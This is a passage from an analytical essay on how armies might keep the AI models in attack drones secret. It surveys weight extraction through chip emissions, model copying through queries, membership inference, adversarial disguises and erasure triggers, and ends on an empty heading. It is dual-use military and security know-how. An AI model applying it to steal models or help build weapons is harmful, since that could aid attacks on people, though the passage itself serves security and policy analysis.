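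Server enclaves have had more testing, and several failed in autumn 2025. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham extracted data from protected cloud servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Another attack, TEE.fail, reached the newest servers by placing a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The device cost under $1,000, although earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from three chipmakers, but the attacker must also control the operating system.

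The manufacturers do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because AMD did not design the protection to stop physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Whoever is right about servers, an army can't assume that this protection covers a captured drone. The attacks may not carry over directly, since a Jetson's memory chips are soldered to the module instead of fitted in a slot.

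### Weights in the radio noise

A captor can also learn about a model without reading the chip's memory. Every processor gives off weak electromagnetic radiation that varies with the numbers it is processing. An attacker who knows the model's inputs can guess a weight, predict how the radiation should vary if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with many measurements.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered some weights this way from two Jetson modules, but not a whole model. They assumed that the software had no flaws to exploit. Their target, EfficientNet-B0, has about five million weights, and recovering each one took about six minutes on the older module. At that rate, recovering them all would take one processor about 57 years, or 1,000 processors about three weeks. This estimate assumes that the later layers are no harder than the first two.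 On the newer Orin Nano they are harder, because the attacker must guess four weights together, which means about four billion combinations instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the computing power to extract the full model but that a state could have enough.

They also assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture, which radiation can help reveal too. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, used a Jetson Nano's emissions to distinguish 15 popular architectures. Hiding the software's performance readings doesn't solve the problem, according to the survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), because someone who holds the module can still measure the chip.

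In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues attacked the specialised circuits that larger models normally use, which the earlier work had not targeted. By combining signals, they recovered one weight from about 10,000 measurements, compared with an average of 300,000 in the 2023 experiments on the same type of module. Their target was still a two-layer test network, and they chose its inputs.

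The table compares the published results. The research on Jetson modules is more relevant to a drone, and the server attacks show how cheap the equipment can be.

| Work | Device | Equipment | Time | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bittner and colleagues, 2021 | Jetson TX2 | Cheap and widely available | 8 hours to first success, then seconds | Start-up code and decryption keys |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2023 | Jetson Nano | Laboratory oscilloscope and probe | 11–12 days of measuring and preparing data, then 6 minutes per weight | 9,564 parameters |
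| Horvath and colleagues, 2023 | Jetson Orin Nano | Laboratory oscilloscope and probe | 2 days, then 5 minutes per weight | 316 parameters |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2026 | Jetson Orin Nano | Laboratory oscilloscope and probe | – | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Naskar, 2026 | Jetson AGX Xavier | None beyond administrator rights | – | All weights of three models |
| KU Leuven, 2025 | Cloud servers | Under 50 euros | – | Protected data |
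| TEE.fail, 2025 | Newer servers | Under $1,000 | 3 minutes | Protected data |

Builders can add shielding or electrical noise, or make the processor do its multiplications in a random order. Randomising the calculations slows the model, a serious drawback in a drone that has to react to what its camera sees. When Horvath and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access, which the owner of an attack drone can't do.

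### Erasing or destroying the model

Erasing the model before the enemy reaches the drone avoids the problem of locks. If the weights are encrypted, the drone needs to erase only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long. Mercury's *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), the summary of a white paper by an American defence-electronics company, describes drones that neutralise their data when they lose contact or detect tampering. It claims that a downed drone then "yields nothing of value", but offers no test results. Loss of contact is also useless as a trigger for a weapon designed to fly without contact.

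The remaining triggers for erasing the key are impact, tampering and time. An impact sensor may not react if the drone is caught in a net or lands softly, as the Geran-3 that came down in sand without fuel probably did. A tamper sensor stops working when its battery dies, so a drone that lies in a field for a week may be safe to open. A timer can erase the key when the flight should be over, if the drone still has power. Holding the key only in working memory is more robust, because the key is lost when the battery dies.

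Physical destruction has similar weaknesses. The warhead usually destroys the computer, but the wrecks that matter most are those whose warheads failed to detonate. A separate charge helps only if it does not depend on the failed battery or firing circuit. It also adds weight and endangers the crews who handle the drone. Even an explosion may leave the storage readable, as it did in the fatal Molniya attack, according to Ukrainian officials.

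Erasure must be very reliable to delay the enemy for long. If one launch in 200 yields a readable capture, the enemy has an even chance of getting one by the 139th launch. If erasure works on 90% of the drones that would otherwise be readable, the even chance comes at launch 1,386, and at 99% it comes at launch 13,863. At September's rate of 2,730 jet-powered Shaheds a month, that takes a day and a half without erasure, about two weeks at 90%, and about five months at 99%. An army that uses fewer weapons would gain more time.

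False triggers count against this gain. If a rough launch or a hard turn sets off the erasure in 1% of drones, an army launching 2,730 a month loses guidance on about 27 of them. It would probably accept that loss for five months of secrecy, but not for two weeks. Engineers can reduce false triggers by making the sensor less sensitive, but it will then miss more soft landings.

The enemy also learns how the trigger works. Ukrainians found the Molniya's self-destruct circuit when they first shot down an AI version. Such a device works best against the first people to open a drone. Later captors who know about it can plan around it, so it becomes less reliable unless the builders keep changing it.

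### The limit on hiding a program

Software developers sometimes try to protect a program by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Ideally, someone with the rewritten program would learn no more from it than they could by giving it inputs and seeing the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

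The proof uses a program that no method can protect. In simplified form, the program has two parts. Part A returns a secret number if its input is a certain long password, and zero otherwise. Part B takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and returns 1 if the result is the secret number. Someone who can only try inputs will practically never guess the password or write a program that makes part B return 1. But someone who has the code of part A, however thoroughly scrambled, can give it to part B and get a 1, so having the code reveals something that trying inputs does not.

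The proof by Barak and his colleagues rules out any single method that a drone maker could use to hide every program. It relies on a program they designed to be impossible to hide, so it doesn't rule out a method that works for image-recognition models.

Cryptographers have since built obfuscation with a weaker guarantee. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 researchers showed how to achieve this using well-studied mathematical assumptions. The known constructions are far too slow to run a model with millions of weights on live video. They also do not ensure that the weights stay hidden, since an enemy may be able to work them out from the model's outputs.

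### Copying a sealed model

Even if a builder could seal a model perfectly, an enemy with a working drone could still query it freely to find pictures that fool it, as the malicious customer did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The enemy can also use the responses as training data for an imitation. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to imitate an online service that recognised handwritten digits, and 84% of the adversarial examples they built on the imitation fooled the service. Digits are easy to recognise, and imitating a model that identifies trucks from the air would take more queries. In 2021 Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries to imitate a CIFAR-10 model without any of its training photographs, and the copy reached 92% of the original's accuracy. A drone that processes 30 images a second would take nearly eight days to answer 20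 million queries. An enemy with suitable photographs of their own would need far fewer.

An enemy who can read a model's precise numerical outputs can sometimes calculate its weights instead of imitating the model. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues recovered a network of 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries. That network was small and simple, and a drone normally reveals only where it steers. The attack is therefore a greater concern for weapons whose builders leave outputs accessible, such as through a diagnostic port, than for well-sealed ones.

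Measurements of the chip can make queries to the model more productive. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that information from these measurements makes copying up to 5.8 times more effective than without it, and that the most useful detail is the size of the images the model accepts.

Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out that online services can limit how many queries a customer makes. A drone could have a limit too, since it needs its model for only one flight. A half-hour flight at 30 images a second uses 54,000 images, and a sealed counter could stop the model after that many. This would prevent copying that takes millions of queries, but not necessarily an attack like the one on the digit service. The enemy could also combine the allowances of several captured drones, and the counter would have to survive tampering.

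An enemy with a working sealed drone can also test a disguise on the drone itself instead of relying on the imitation. They can photograph a painted truck from the air, show the drone the photographs and see whether it still steers towards the truck. The seal then protects the weights but doesn't stop the enemy from learning which disguise works.

### Months gained and skill required

Nobody has published a timed attempt to extract the model from a protected drone. The delays below are estimated from the module experiments, assuming the enemy recovers a working computer from the wreck.

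| Protection | Who could defeat it | Delay the first time | Delay for later drones of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone who can copy files | Hours to days | Hours |
| Encrypted storage | A software engineer who can gain administrator rights | Days to weeks | Hours |
| Encryption and secure boot, on a chip with a known flaw | An electronics specialist with a modest laboratory | Weeks to a few months | Hours to days |
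| Encryption and secure boot, on a chip with no known flaw | A well-funded state laboratory | Months, possibly over a year | Days to months |

The last column matters because most of the enemy's work goes into finding a method. In the TX2 experiment, the attack took eight hours the first time and seconds after that. An army that replaces its model every six months therefore gets the full delay only once, unless it also changes the hardware or closes the flaw. The radiation attack is an exception because the enemy must repeat the measurements and calculation for each new set of weights, though not the study of the chip.

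Even basic protection, such as encrypted storage with secure boot, would probably have kept Ukrainian investigators from reading the Molniya's files directly, and a small workshop might never get past it. A state short of engineers would have to choose which captured drones were worth the effort. Against a state with a good laboratory, the protection would more realistically last a few months, which may be enough if the model will be out of service by then.

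These delays apply only to extracting the weights. If the captured drone still runs, the enemy can begin testing disguises on it within days, however well the weights are protected. Loading the key at launch and keeping it only in working memory addresses both problems, because once the power fails, the enemy can neither decrypt the weights nor run the model.

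## Which parts of an AI-enabled weapon can stay secret?

A key held only in working memory can protect the weights, but a drone also carries other parts and data, from its camera to the coordinates of its target. Some of these would help an enemy little, and some of the most useful information stays on the army's own computers. The value of keeping a part secret depends on whether it is on board, whether the enemy can see it or infer it by watching attacks, how quickly the army can replace it, and what the enemy would gain by learning about it.

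### Hardware, autopilot and architecture

Hardware is the hardest part to keep secret. According to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published data on the missile's Nvidia module along with 35 components from Russian weapons, including a Chinese camera from the Geran-4 and parts of a sensor that Russia has begun fitting to the Geran-2 to find air-defence radars by their emissions. A crew that knows about the sensor has a reason to switch off its radar when a Geran approaches.

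ODIN, a US Army guide to military equipment, lists the computers in the Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance version of the Molniya. BGR's *Russia Is Turning Cheap Attack Drones Into Recon Tools Using Common Tech* reports that they are a Chinese mini PC running Windows 11 and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists. An enemy can buy the same parts to practise on. Tom's Hardware gives a starting price of $249 for the Jetson Orin range. Replacing a camera or a computer means finding a new supplier and often redesigning the drone, so the hardware usually stays in service long after the enemy has identified it.

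Autopilot software can be public from the start. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that keeps an aircraft stable and flies it along a route, grew out of a hobby project. Its founder, Chris Anderson, built an early prototype with a Lego robotics kit and started a website for drone builders in 2007 (Rudra, *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*). In June 2025, Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in Operation Spider Web, launching drones from lorries to attack several Russian air bases on the same day. *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, published by 404 Media, reports that the attack destroyed a third of Russia's strategic bombers. That figure came from the Ukrainian side, and American officials' estimates were lower.

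Russian engineers had been able to read ArduPilot's code for 18 years, but this did not save the bombers. Ukraine had kept the plan secret, including the targets, the date and the lorries. Its security service claimed to have prepared the operation for more than a year. Knowing how software keeps a drone level gives a defender almost nothing to act on, whereas a day's warning would have let Russia move the aircraft. A surprise attack is an easy test of whether the code can be public, though, because the defenders had no time to exploit what they knew about it. In a long campaign, they could look for errors in the code or study how it reacts to false satellite signals.

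Users control much of ArduPilot's behaviour through settings, such as whether an aircraft returns, lands or carries on when it loses its radio link. An enemy can read the settings from a captured controller, but a crew can change them in minutes. The code therefore comes closer to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle than any other large part of the drone's software.

An army gains little by hiding a model's architecture. Developers usually choose a published design, and a small onboard computer limits the choice further. If the enemy thinks 15 designs are equally likely, the hidden choice has only 3.9 bits of Shannon entropy. Hiding it may still be useful until the enemy captures a weapon, because attacks on models that compare aerial images seldom carried over to a different architecture. After that, the enemy can normally read the architecture from the same files as the weights.

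### Weights, target classes and thresholds

Nobody can work out a drone's model weights by watching it attack. Each pass over an object reveals roughly one bit of information, which is whether the drone dives. YOLOv11n, a detector small enough for a cheap drone, takes up 5 megabytes, or 40 million bits. Even if Ukrainians had observed one decision by each of the 2,730 jet-powered Shaheds launched in September 2026, they would have had only 2,730 bits.

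An observer also can't use methods that calculate weights from a model's precise outputs. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) reports a method that recovers the weights of networks with up to 100 times as many parameters as training images, where earlier methods failed. The networks recognised handwritten digits, a much easier task than finding a truck in a field. For now, an enemy needs a captured unit to get a detector's weights, and good protection can then delay them by some months.

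Target classes are harder to hide. Investigators read the Molniya's list of target classes from its code, and defenders had already seen which objects the trial drones were hitting. Replacing the name "propane tank" with a number would delay captors only slightly, because they could show the model a picture of a propane tank and see which number it returned.

Makers also advertise what their systems recognise. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a module that marks possible targets with a rectangle and distinguishes classes of vehicles. Two Ukrainian brigades tested it in combat before the maker put it on sale. The description doesn't list the classes, but a Russian reader would learn that the module recognises vehicles.

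The decision threshold is the confidence score above which the drone treats an object as a target, so it determines which disguises work. In car-park tests by Wang and colleagues, the average confidence with the surrogate patch was 0.55. That average would be low enough to fool a drone with a threshold of 0.6 but not one with a threshold of 0.5.

The threshold makes a poor key, even though a crew can change it before every launch, because its useful range is narrow. If the threshold is too low, the drone attacks bushes and shadows, and if it is too high, the drone ignores real trucks. Suppose the crew can choose any value from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05. That gives nine values, or about 3 bits, and the enemy doesn't have to guess which one is in use, because a disguise that brings a truck's score below 0.3 works against all of them.

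An enemy who has the weights but not the threshold can estimate it by observing attacks. They photograph objects that drones attacked or ignored, run the pictures through the captured model and note the scores. The threshold should lie between the highest score that a drone ignored and the lowest that it attacked. If *n* scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between those two averages about

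2/(n + 1)

so 20 observations would narrow the threshold to a range of about 0.1, and 50 to about 0.04. Real estimates would take more observations, because photographs from the ground don't match what the drone's camera saw, and a drone may ignore an object for other reasons.

Defenders can test covers against drones without having the model's weights. They could leave out covered and uncovered dummy tanks and record how often drones attack each kind. If a cover reduced the attack rate from 60% to 30%, 100 passes over each kind would show the difference clearly, but ten passes would not. Defenders would learn whether the cover works, which is what they need to know, even though they wouldn't learn the threshold. Launching thousands of drones lets the enemy collect this information even if every drone explodes.

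### Terrain images, coordinates and communication keys

The V2U probably stores its terrain images on a 128-gigabyte drive, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That is far more space than one flight needs. At half a metre per pixel, an uncompressed colour image of one square kilometre takes up 12 megabytes, so the drive could hold images of more than 10,000 square kilometres. A strip 40 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide, enough to cover a Molniya's whole declared range, would take up less than 1 gigabyte.

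Loading the same images of a large area onto every drone is convenient, but the enemy then learns about more than the flight that failed. Images of a second city suggest that the army plans to attack it. Even a strip of images for a single flight may reveal where the drone took off. Autopilots such as ArduPilot can also log satellite positions on board from take-off onwards, so a wreck may contain the launch site even if nobody loaded it.

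The target's coordinates are usually of little use to the enemy after the attack, since the enemy can see where the drone was heading. A list of other targets is more damaging to lose, because the enemy can move equipment or reinforce air defences at those sites before the next attack.

Communication keys fit Kerckhoffs's principle best, because armies designed their procedures to cope with losing them. In an unusual example, the V2U drone had a modem for piloting it over the mobile phone network, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian carrier, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement that the drone lacked the parts an operator would need, although only some of the drones may have had the modem.

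A SIM card contains a secret number that it shares with the phone company. In this case the phone company was on Ukraine's side, so Ukraine could have the card blocked and look for other cards with similar connection records. Each card has its own number, so blocking one doesn't disconnect the others. A key shared by a whole fleet is much riskier, because a captor could use it to read or imitate the radio traffic of every drone until the army changed the key. The Molniya with no antenna avoids the problem because it has no link to protect.

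### What weights reveal about training photographs

An army doesn't have to put its training photographs in the weapon, but the weights are computed from them, so an enemy who captures the weapon may be able to recover facts about the photographs. This matters most if a photograph came from an agent, a secret satellite or a hacked camera, because the enemy would learn that the army had such a source.

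Membership inference tests whether developers trained a model on a particular picture. It works because models tend to be slightly more confident about pictures from their training set than about new ones. A captor can use it only on pictures it already has. For example, an army that suspected photographs had leaked from one of its depots could run them through a captured model to look for signs that the enemy had trained on them.

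*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading method for identifying a model's training data against image classifiers. The attacker trains many comparison models, some with a given picture and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Each experiment used 256 models, each trained on about half of the images. The table gives the share of training pictures that the attack identified when it was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of other pictures. Random guessing at that setting would identify 0.1%.

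| Images | Training method | Accuracy on new images | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | As in earlier tests of the attack | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra measures against memorising | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same measures, starting from a model trained on a large public collection | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs | As in earlier tests of the attack | 98.7% | 0.27% |
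| Traffic signs | Extra measures, starting from a model trained on a large public collection | 98.9% | 0.11% |

The measures against memorising included changing the colours of training images and mixing pieces of different images. Together with the pretrained model, they made the classifier more accurate as well as harder to attack, so a competent weapon developer would probably use them anyway. The attack also flagged some pictures that were not in the training data. With the best training method and a much stricter setting, about 71% of the flagged CIFAR-10 pictures were actually training pictures on average, assuming that one candidate in ten was. The figure varied widely from model to model.

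These attackers saw only the model's outputs, but a captor may also have its weights. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to a model's internals helped only marginally. In *LeakBoost*, however, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) report that probing a model's internal calculations substantially improved results on several image collections when few false alarms were allowed. A captor would therefore probably do better than the table suggests, but it is unclear how much better against a model that is already well protected.

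Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that identifies more training pictures than the leading attacks with less than 5% of the computing. If that saving applied to an attack that uses 256 comparison models, the attack would take less computing than training 13 of them.

Some weapon models are more exposed than these averages imply. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on pretrained models that developers had adapted using a smaller collection of pictures. Most attacks worked better when there were fewer pictures per class. The strongest attacks worked about equally well whether developers had retrained the whole model or only its last layer. An army may have thousands of pictures of a common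 truck but only a dozen of a new radar, and the radar pictures are more likely to come from a secret source.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, reports that models trained to resist adversarial examples leak more about their training data, and that the leakage increases as they become more resistant. An army that hardens its model in case the enemy captures it may therefore expose more of its training photographs if the enemy does capture it.

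Future drones may use a single model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers often train such models on small datasets, repeating the same data many times, and the models output whole sequences of movements that an attacker can analyse. Both probably make them easier to attack than an ordinary detector.

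Data reconstruction is a more ambitious attack that tries to recover the training images themselves from the weights. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports near-perfect copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images recovered from a small network. The method needs the last layer's weights from before training, which a captured drone would not normally contain. It also works only if the last layer has more parameters than the total count of numbers in the training images. The 100 images contain 307,200 numbers (3,072 each), and the network's last layer had four times as many parameters.

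A drone's detector is far below that limit. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. A 5-megabyte detector has at most about 5 million weights, at one byte each. Even if all the weights counted towards the limit, instead of just those in the last layer, they would be enough for only four images, and developers train on thousands.

Small training sets are again the exception. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a network that takes a classifier's weights as input and outputs a picture. The attacker prepares it by training many similar classifiers on known pictures. It could rebuild one training picture per class from classifiers adapted using as few as 10 or 40 pictures.

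An attacker who reconstructs training data inexactly can still learn what sort of data the model was trained on. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, from which an attacker might recover pictures of cats and dogs, but not the original ones. Someone who captures a weapon, however, can learn the sort of training data more easily by showing the model photographs and seeing what it recognises.

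Someone who captures a drone is therefore unlikely to recover the army's photograph collection from it, but could sometimes confirm that the collection contained a particular picture. An army can avoid most of this risk by using its most sensitive photographs only to test models, since pictures not used in training leave almost no trace in the weights. Training on simulated images also helps. If Kushnikov is right that the Molniya was trained in virtual reality to recognise its targets, its weights would reveal little about Russian agents or satellites.

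### Test reports and models that have not flown

Test reports never need to leave the laboratory, and until the enemy captures an intact drone, they are among the most valuable documents it could steal. A report might show that the model often misses trucks in snow or under netting. The enemy could exploit that weakness immediately, without having any part of the drone.

After a capture, the enemy can produce much of the report themselves. A model that processes 30 images a second takes less than six minutes to process 10,000 photographs. The enemy also has better photographs for this purpose than the owner, because they can photograph their own vehicles in every season and under every kind of cover. They may well find failures that the owner never tested for.

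A captor with one damaged drone can't repeat the owner's test flights, which show how the whole weapon behaves, including how it turns and whether the warhead goes off. The captor also won't know which failures the owner has noticed and plans to fix. That information stays useful for longer than knowledge of the failures themselves, because the enemy could use it to work out which disguises will still work against the next version.

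Armies can hide a model that has not flown more completely than any other part of an AI-enabled weapon, so they keep some models in reserve. But a reserve model may share weaknesses with one the enemy already has, especially if developers made it by further training a version the enemy captured. Trial flights over enemy territory may also end the secrecy, as they did for the Geran-3.

### Tactics and numbers

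Armies and their suppliers often publish the size of a drone programme before the enemy captures anything. *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens* reports that Germany is paying $100 million to fit about 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike drones with Auterion's guidance kits, which raise the price of each drone from about $400 to nearly $2,000. Auterion's chief executive said that a pilot can mark a target from up to 800 metres away and let the drone finish the attack. According to the article, the drone steers by its main camera alone. Russian planners could conclude that smoke may help against these drones and that jamming them over the last 800 metres will not.

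Tactics become visible when an army uses them. Ukrainian observers saw that Russia launched the Molniyas in waves, according to Meduza. Beskrestnov reported that Russia was training the V2U to dodge interceptor drones, and interceptor crews would notice the first time one did. A new tactic can still be decisive once, as at the Russian air bases, so secrecy matters most before the first attack.

Numbers leak through serial numbers as well. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If factories number their products in order from 1, and the enemy captures *k* of them, the largest number being *m*, a good estimate of the total is

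N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

If Ukraine recovered 14 drones and the highest serial number was 2,540, the estimate of total production would be about 2,720. Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate that Germany had built 327 tanks in August 1942, while conventional intelligence put the figure at 1,550. German records later showed 342. A factory can prevent such estimates at almost no cost by numbering both its products and the parts inside them at random.

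### Load less and let it expire

An army can limit the damage from a capture by loading each drone with only the data its flight needs. Suppose again that one launch in 200 ends in an intact capture. An army that launches 2,730 drones a month then loses about 14 intact. If each drone carries the same list of 50 targets, the first capture reveals all 50. If each carries only its own target, the 14 captures reveal at most 14, and the enemy could probably have guessed most of those from where the drones came down. The army can limit terrain images and target classes in the same way, since a drone sent to a petrol station doesn't need to recognise ships.

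Separate loads take more work because crews have to prepare a file for each flight, and a hurried crew may load the wrong one. A drone with a narrow strip of images can get lost if the wind blows it outside the strip, and a drone with one target can't switch to another if the first is gone. Wider strips and a second target may be worth the risk, but loading a whole region because the drive has room is hard to justify.

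The data also need an expiry date. A program that refuses to open the files after a certain day is weak protection, because a captor who controls the computer can change its clock. Encrypting the files with a key that is erased when the power fails is stronger. The most dependable method is for the army to change whatever the data would reveal on a date set in advance, whether or not it knows of a capture, as signallers do with their keys. This works even if the other two protections fail, because it doesn't rely on the captured weapon.

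The right expiry date differs for each kind of data. A launch site's location stops being sensitive once the crew leaves, which may be within the hour. A route should expire before the enemy can study a wreck and move air defences under the route, probably within days. A list of fixed targets, such as fuel depots, has no useful expiry date because the targets cannot move, so it should not be on board.

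The table sorts the parts by how long an army can keep them secret from an enemy who recovers a working computer.

| Part | On board? | Can the enemy see or infer it from use? | Can the army replace it quickly? | What the enemy gains | How long it stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and sensors | Yes | Partly | No | Suppliers, limits of the sensors, a copy to practise on | Lost at first capture |
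| Autopilot software | Yes | Partly, and often public | Settings yes, code no | Little, unless the code has an exploitable error | Lost at first capture |
| Architecture | Yes | No, but often guessable | No | A better surrogate | Lost at first capture |
| Target classes | Yes | Yes, from where drones strike | Partly | Which objects to protect | Lost at first capture, if not before |
| Weights | Yes | No | In weeks or months | A way to design and test disguises | Limited: up to some months with good protection |
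| Decision threshold | Yes | Yes, from many attacks | Yes | How good a disguise must be | Limited: until enough attacks |
| Terrain images and coordinates | Yes | Partly | Yes | Routes, launch sites, future targets | Limited: should expire within hours or days |
| Communication keys | Only with a radio link | No | Yes | Access to one drone's link, or to all if they share a key | Limited: until the next change |
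| Tactics and numbers | Partly | Yes | Tactics yes, numbers no | Time to prepare a defence | Limited: until first use, often less |
| Training data | No, but the weights hold traces | Hardly | No | Confirmation that the army had certain photographs | Can stay secret, except for small sets |
| Test reports | No | Partly, by testing a captured model | – | Known failures and plans to fix them | Can stay secret, but worth less after a capture |
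| Models not yet deployed | No | No, unless they resemble a captured one | – | A head start on the next disguise | Can stay secret until the first flight |

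## Does openness make a weapon more secure, as it does a cipher?

An army can keep a model almost completely secret until it first flies, but it could instead publish the model and invite researchers to look for weaknesses. Cryptographers treat ciphers this way, and they often defend Kerckhoffs's principle by arguing that if many outsiders examine a design, an honest one may find its flaws before an enemy does. The US government chose its Advanced Encryption Standard this way. In 1998 it published 15 candidate ciphers and invited anyone to attack them. Cryptographers found a serious weakness in one of them, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. The government picked the winner in 2000, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to break it since.

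Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will study it. The Heartbleed flaw remained in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protects much of the world's web traffic, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Scrutiny also helps only if the owner can act on the findings. Nobody was yet relying on Magenta, so the government simply dropped it. An army that learns of a flaw in a model already loaded on thousands of drones has to retrain, test and reload it, and the enemy can read the same report in the meantime.

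### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to explain why computer experts and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) considers how much revealing a secret helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Combining these two effects gives four cases, which he calls paradigms.

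| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |

The terms "defender" and "attacker" can be confusing when applied to weapons. The defender is the side protecting the secret, so the army that launches a drone is the defender of its model even while the drone is attacking. The attacker is the enemy trying to defeat the model, perhaps by disguising a truck.

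Swire concludes that disclosure in a military setting tends to help attackers and not defenders. An army knows its own people, so it can tell them about a flaw privately and order them to fix it. A software company with millions of unknown customers can hardly warn them all without also warning hackers.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on what Swire calls uniqueness, or how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Five variables determine it:

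1. how well hiding the defence works against the first attack
2. the number of attacks
3. how much attackers learn from each attack
4. how far they share what they learn
5. how far the defender can change the defence before the next attack

Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a householder who covers a pit with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in. If he survives, he will avoid the pit next time, as will any companions, and if he posts its location online, so will everyone else. The householder can restore the surprise by digging new pits at random between visits. A hidden camera, by contrast, can work for years, because trespassers usually learn nothing about it from being filmed.

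Swire rates the variables only as high or low, and the learning variable is hard to judge even on that scale. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post that otherwise praises the paper, warns that defenders who underestimate what attackers learn will make bad decisions, such as assuming that a secret will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed in reply that what attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

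### One missile and 5,000 drones

Suppose an army builds one missile to destroy one bunker, and 5,000 identical drones to attack trucks. Both carry a recognition model that the enemy has never seen. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the enemy captures one in every 200 launched weapons intact.

| Variable | One missile | 5,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hiding on the first attack | High | High |
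| Number of attacks | 1 | 5,000 |
| What the enemy learns | Little, and too late to use | A great deal, from about 25 intact captures |
| Sharing | Makes no difference | Fast, within one army |
| Changing the defence | Unnecessary | Slow, because every drone needs a new model |

Hiding the missile's model is clearly worthwhile. The enemy has one chance to fool it and no earlier missile to study, and there is only a 0.5% chance that they will recover the missile intact afterwards. Even then, what they learn is useless unless the army that built it has more missiles like it. Publishing the model would let the enemy test covers for the bunker in advance, and outside scrutiny would add little to what the army's own testers could provide.

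For the drones, the number of attacks depends on what counts as an attack, which people argued about after Swire circulated his paper. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that people who attack a program usually analyse a copy they control. They can run it as often as they like and reset it whenever something goes wrong, so traps inside the program don't stop them. Swire answered that attackers can't always do this, for example when the program runs on somebody else's system.

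Both points apply to the drones, but at different times. Before the first intact capture, the model runs only on the owner's system, and the enemy learns a little from each strike. Afterwards, the enemy can test disguises on its own copy. On average, the first capture comes at about the 200th launch, which leaves 4,800 drones to fly. Publishing the weights would help the enemy greatly before that capture and very little after it. In Swire's terms, the capture moves the drone from the military case to the public-domain case for that enemy, though other enemies may still have no copy.

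The answer for the drones also depends on how fast the army uses them. At the rate Russia launched jet-powered Shaheds in September 2026, 5,000 would last less than two months. If the enemy needs about five months to develop a countermeasure, the army could launch every drone before the countermeasure is ready. At 250 a month, the stock would last 20 months. The enemy would probably capture its first drone within the first month, and roughly 3,500 drones would face a prepared enemy. An army that must rely on secrecy should therefore save up its drones and use them quickly. Even that may not be fast enough if the enemy gets readable weights and needs much less than five months.

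In his draft, Swire found that knowledge of flaws often spreads slowly among ordinary hackers, many of whom run other people's scripts without understanding them. But he thought it prudent to assume that a skilled, well-funded wartime enemy knows every flaw the owner knows. This is close to Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system, although Swire's model still favours secrecy for a weapon that an army uses only once.

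### Who looks for the flaws first?

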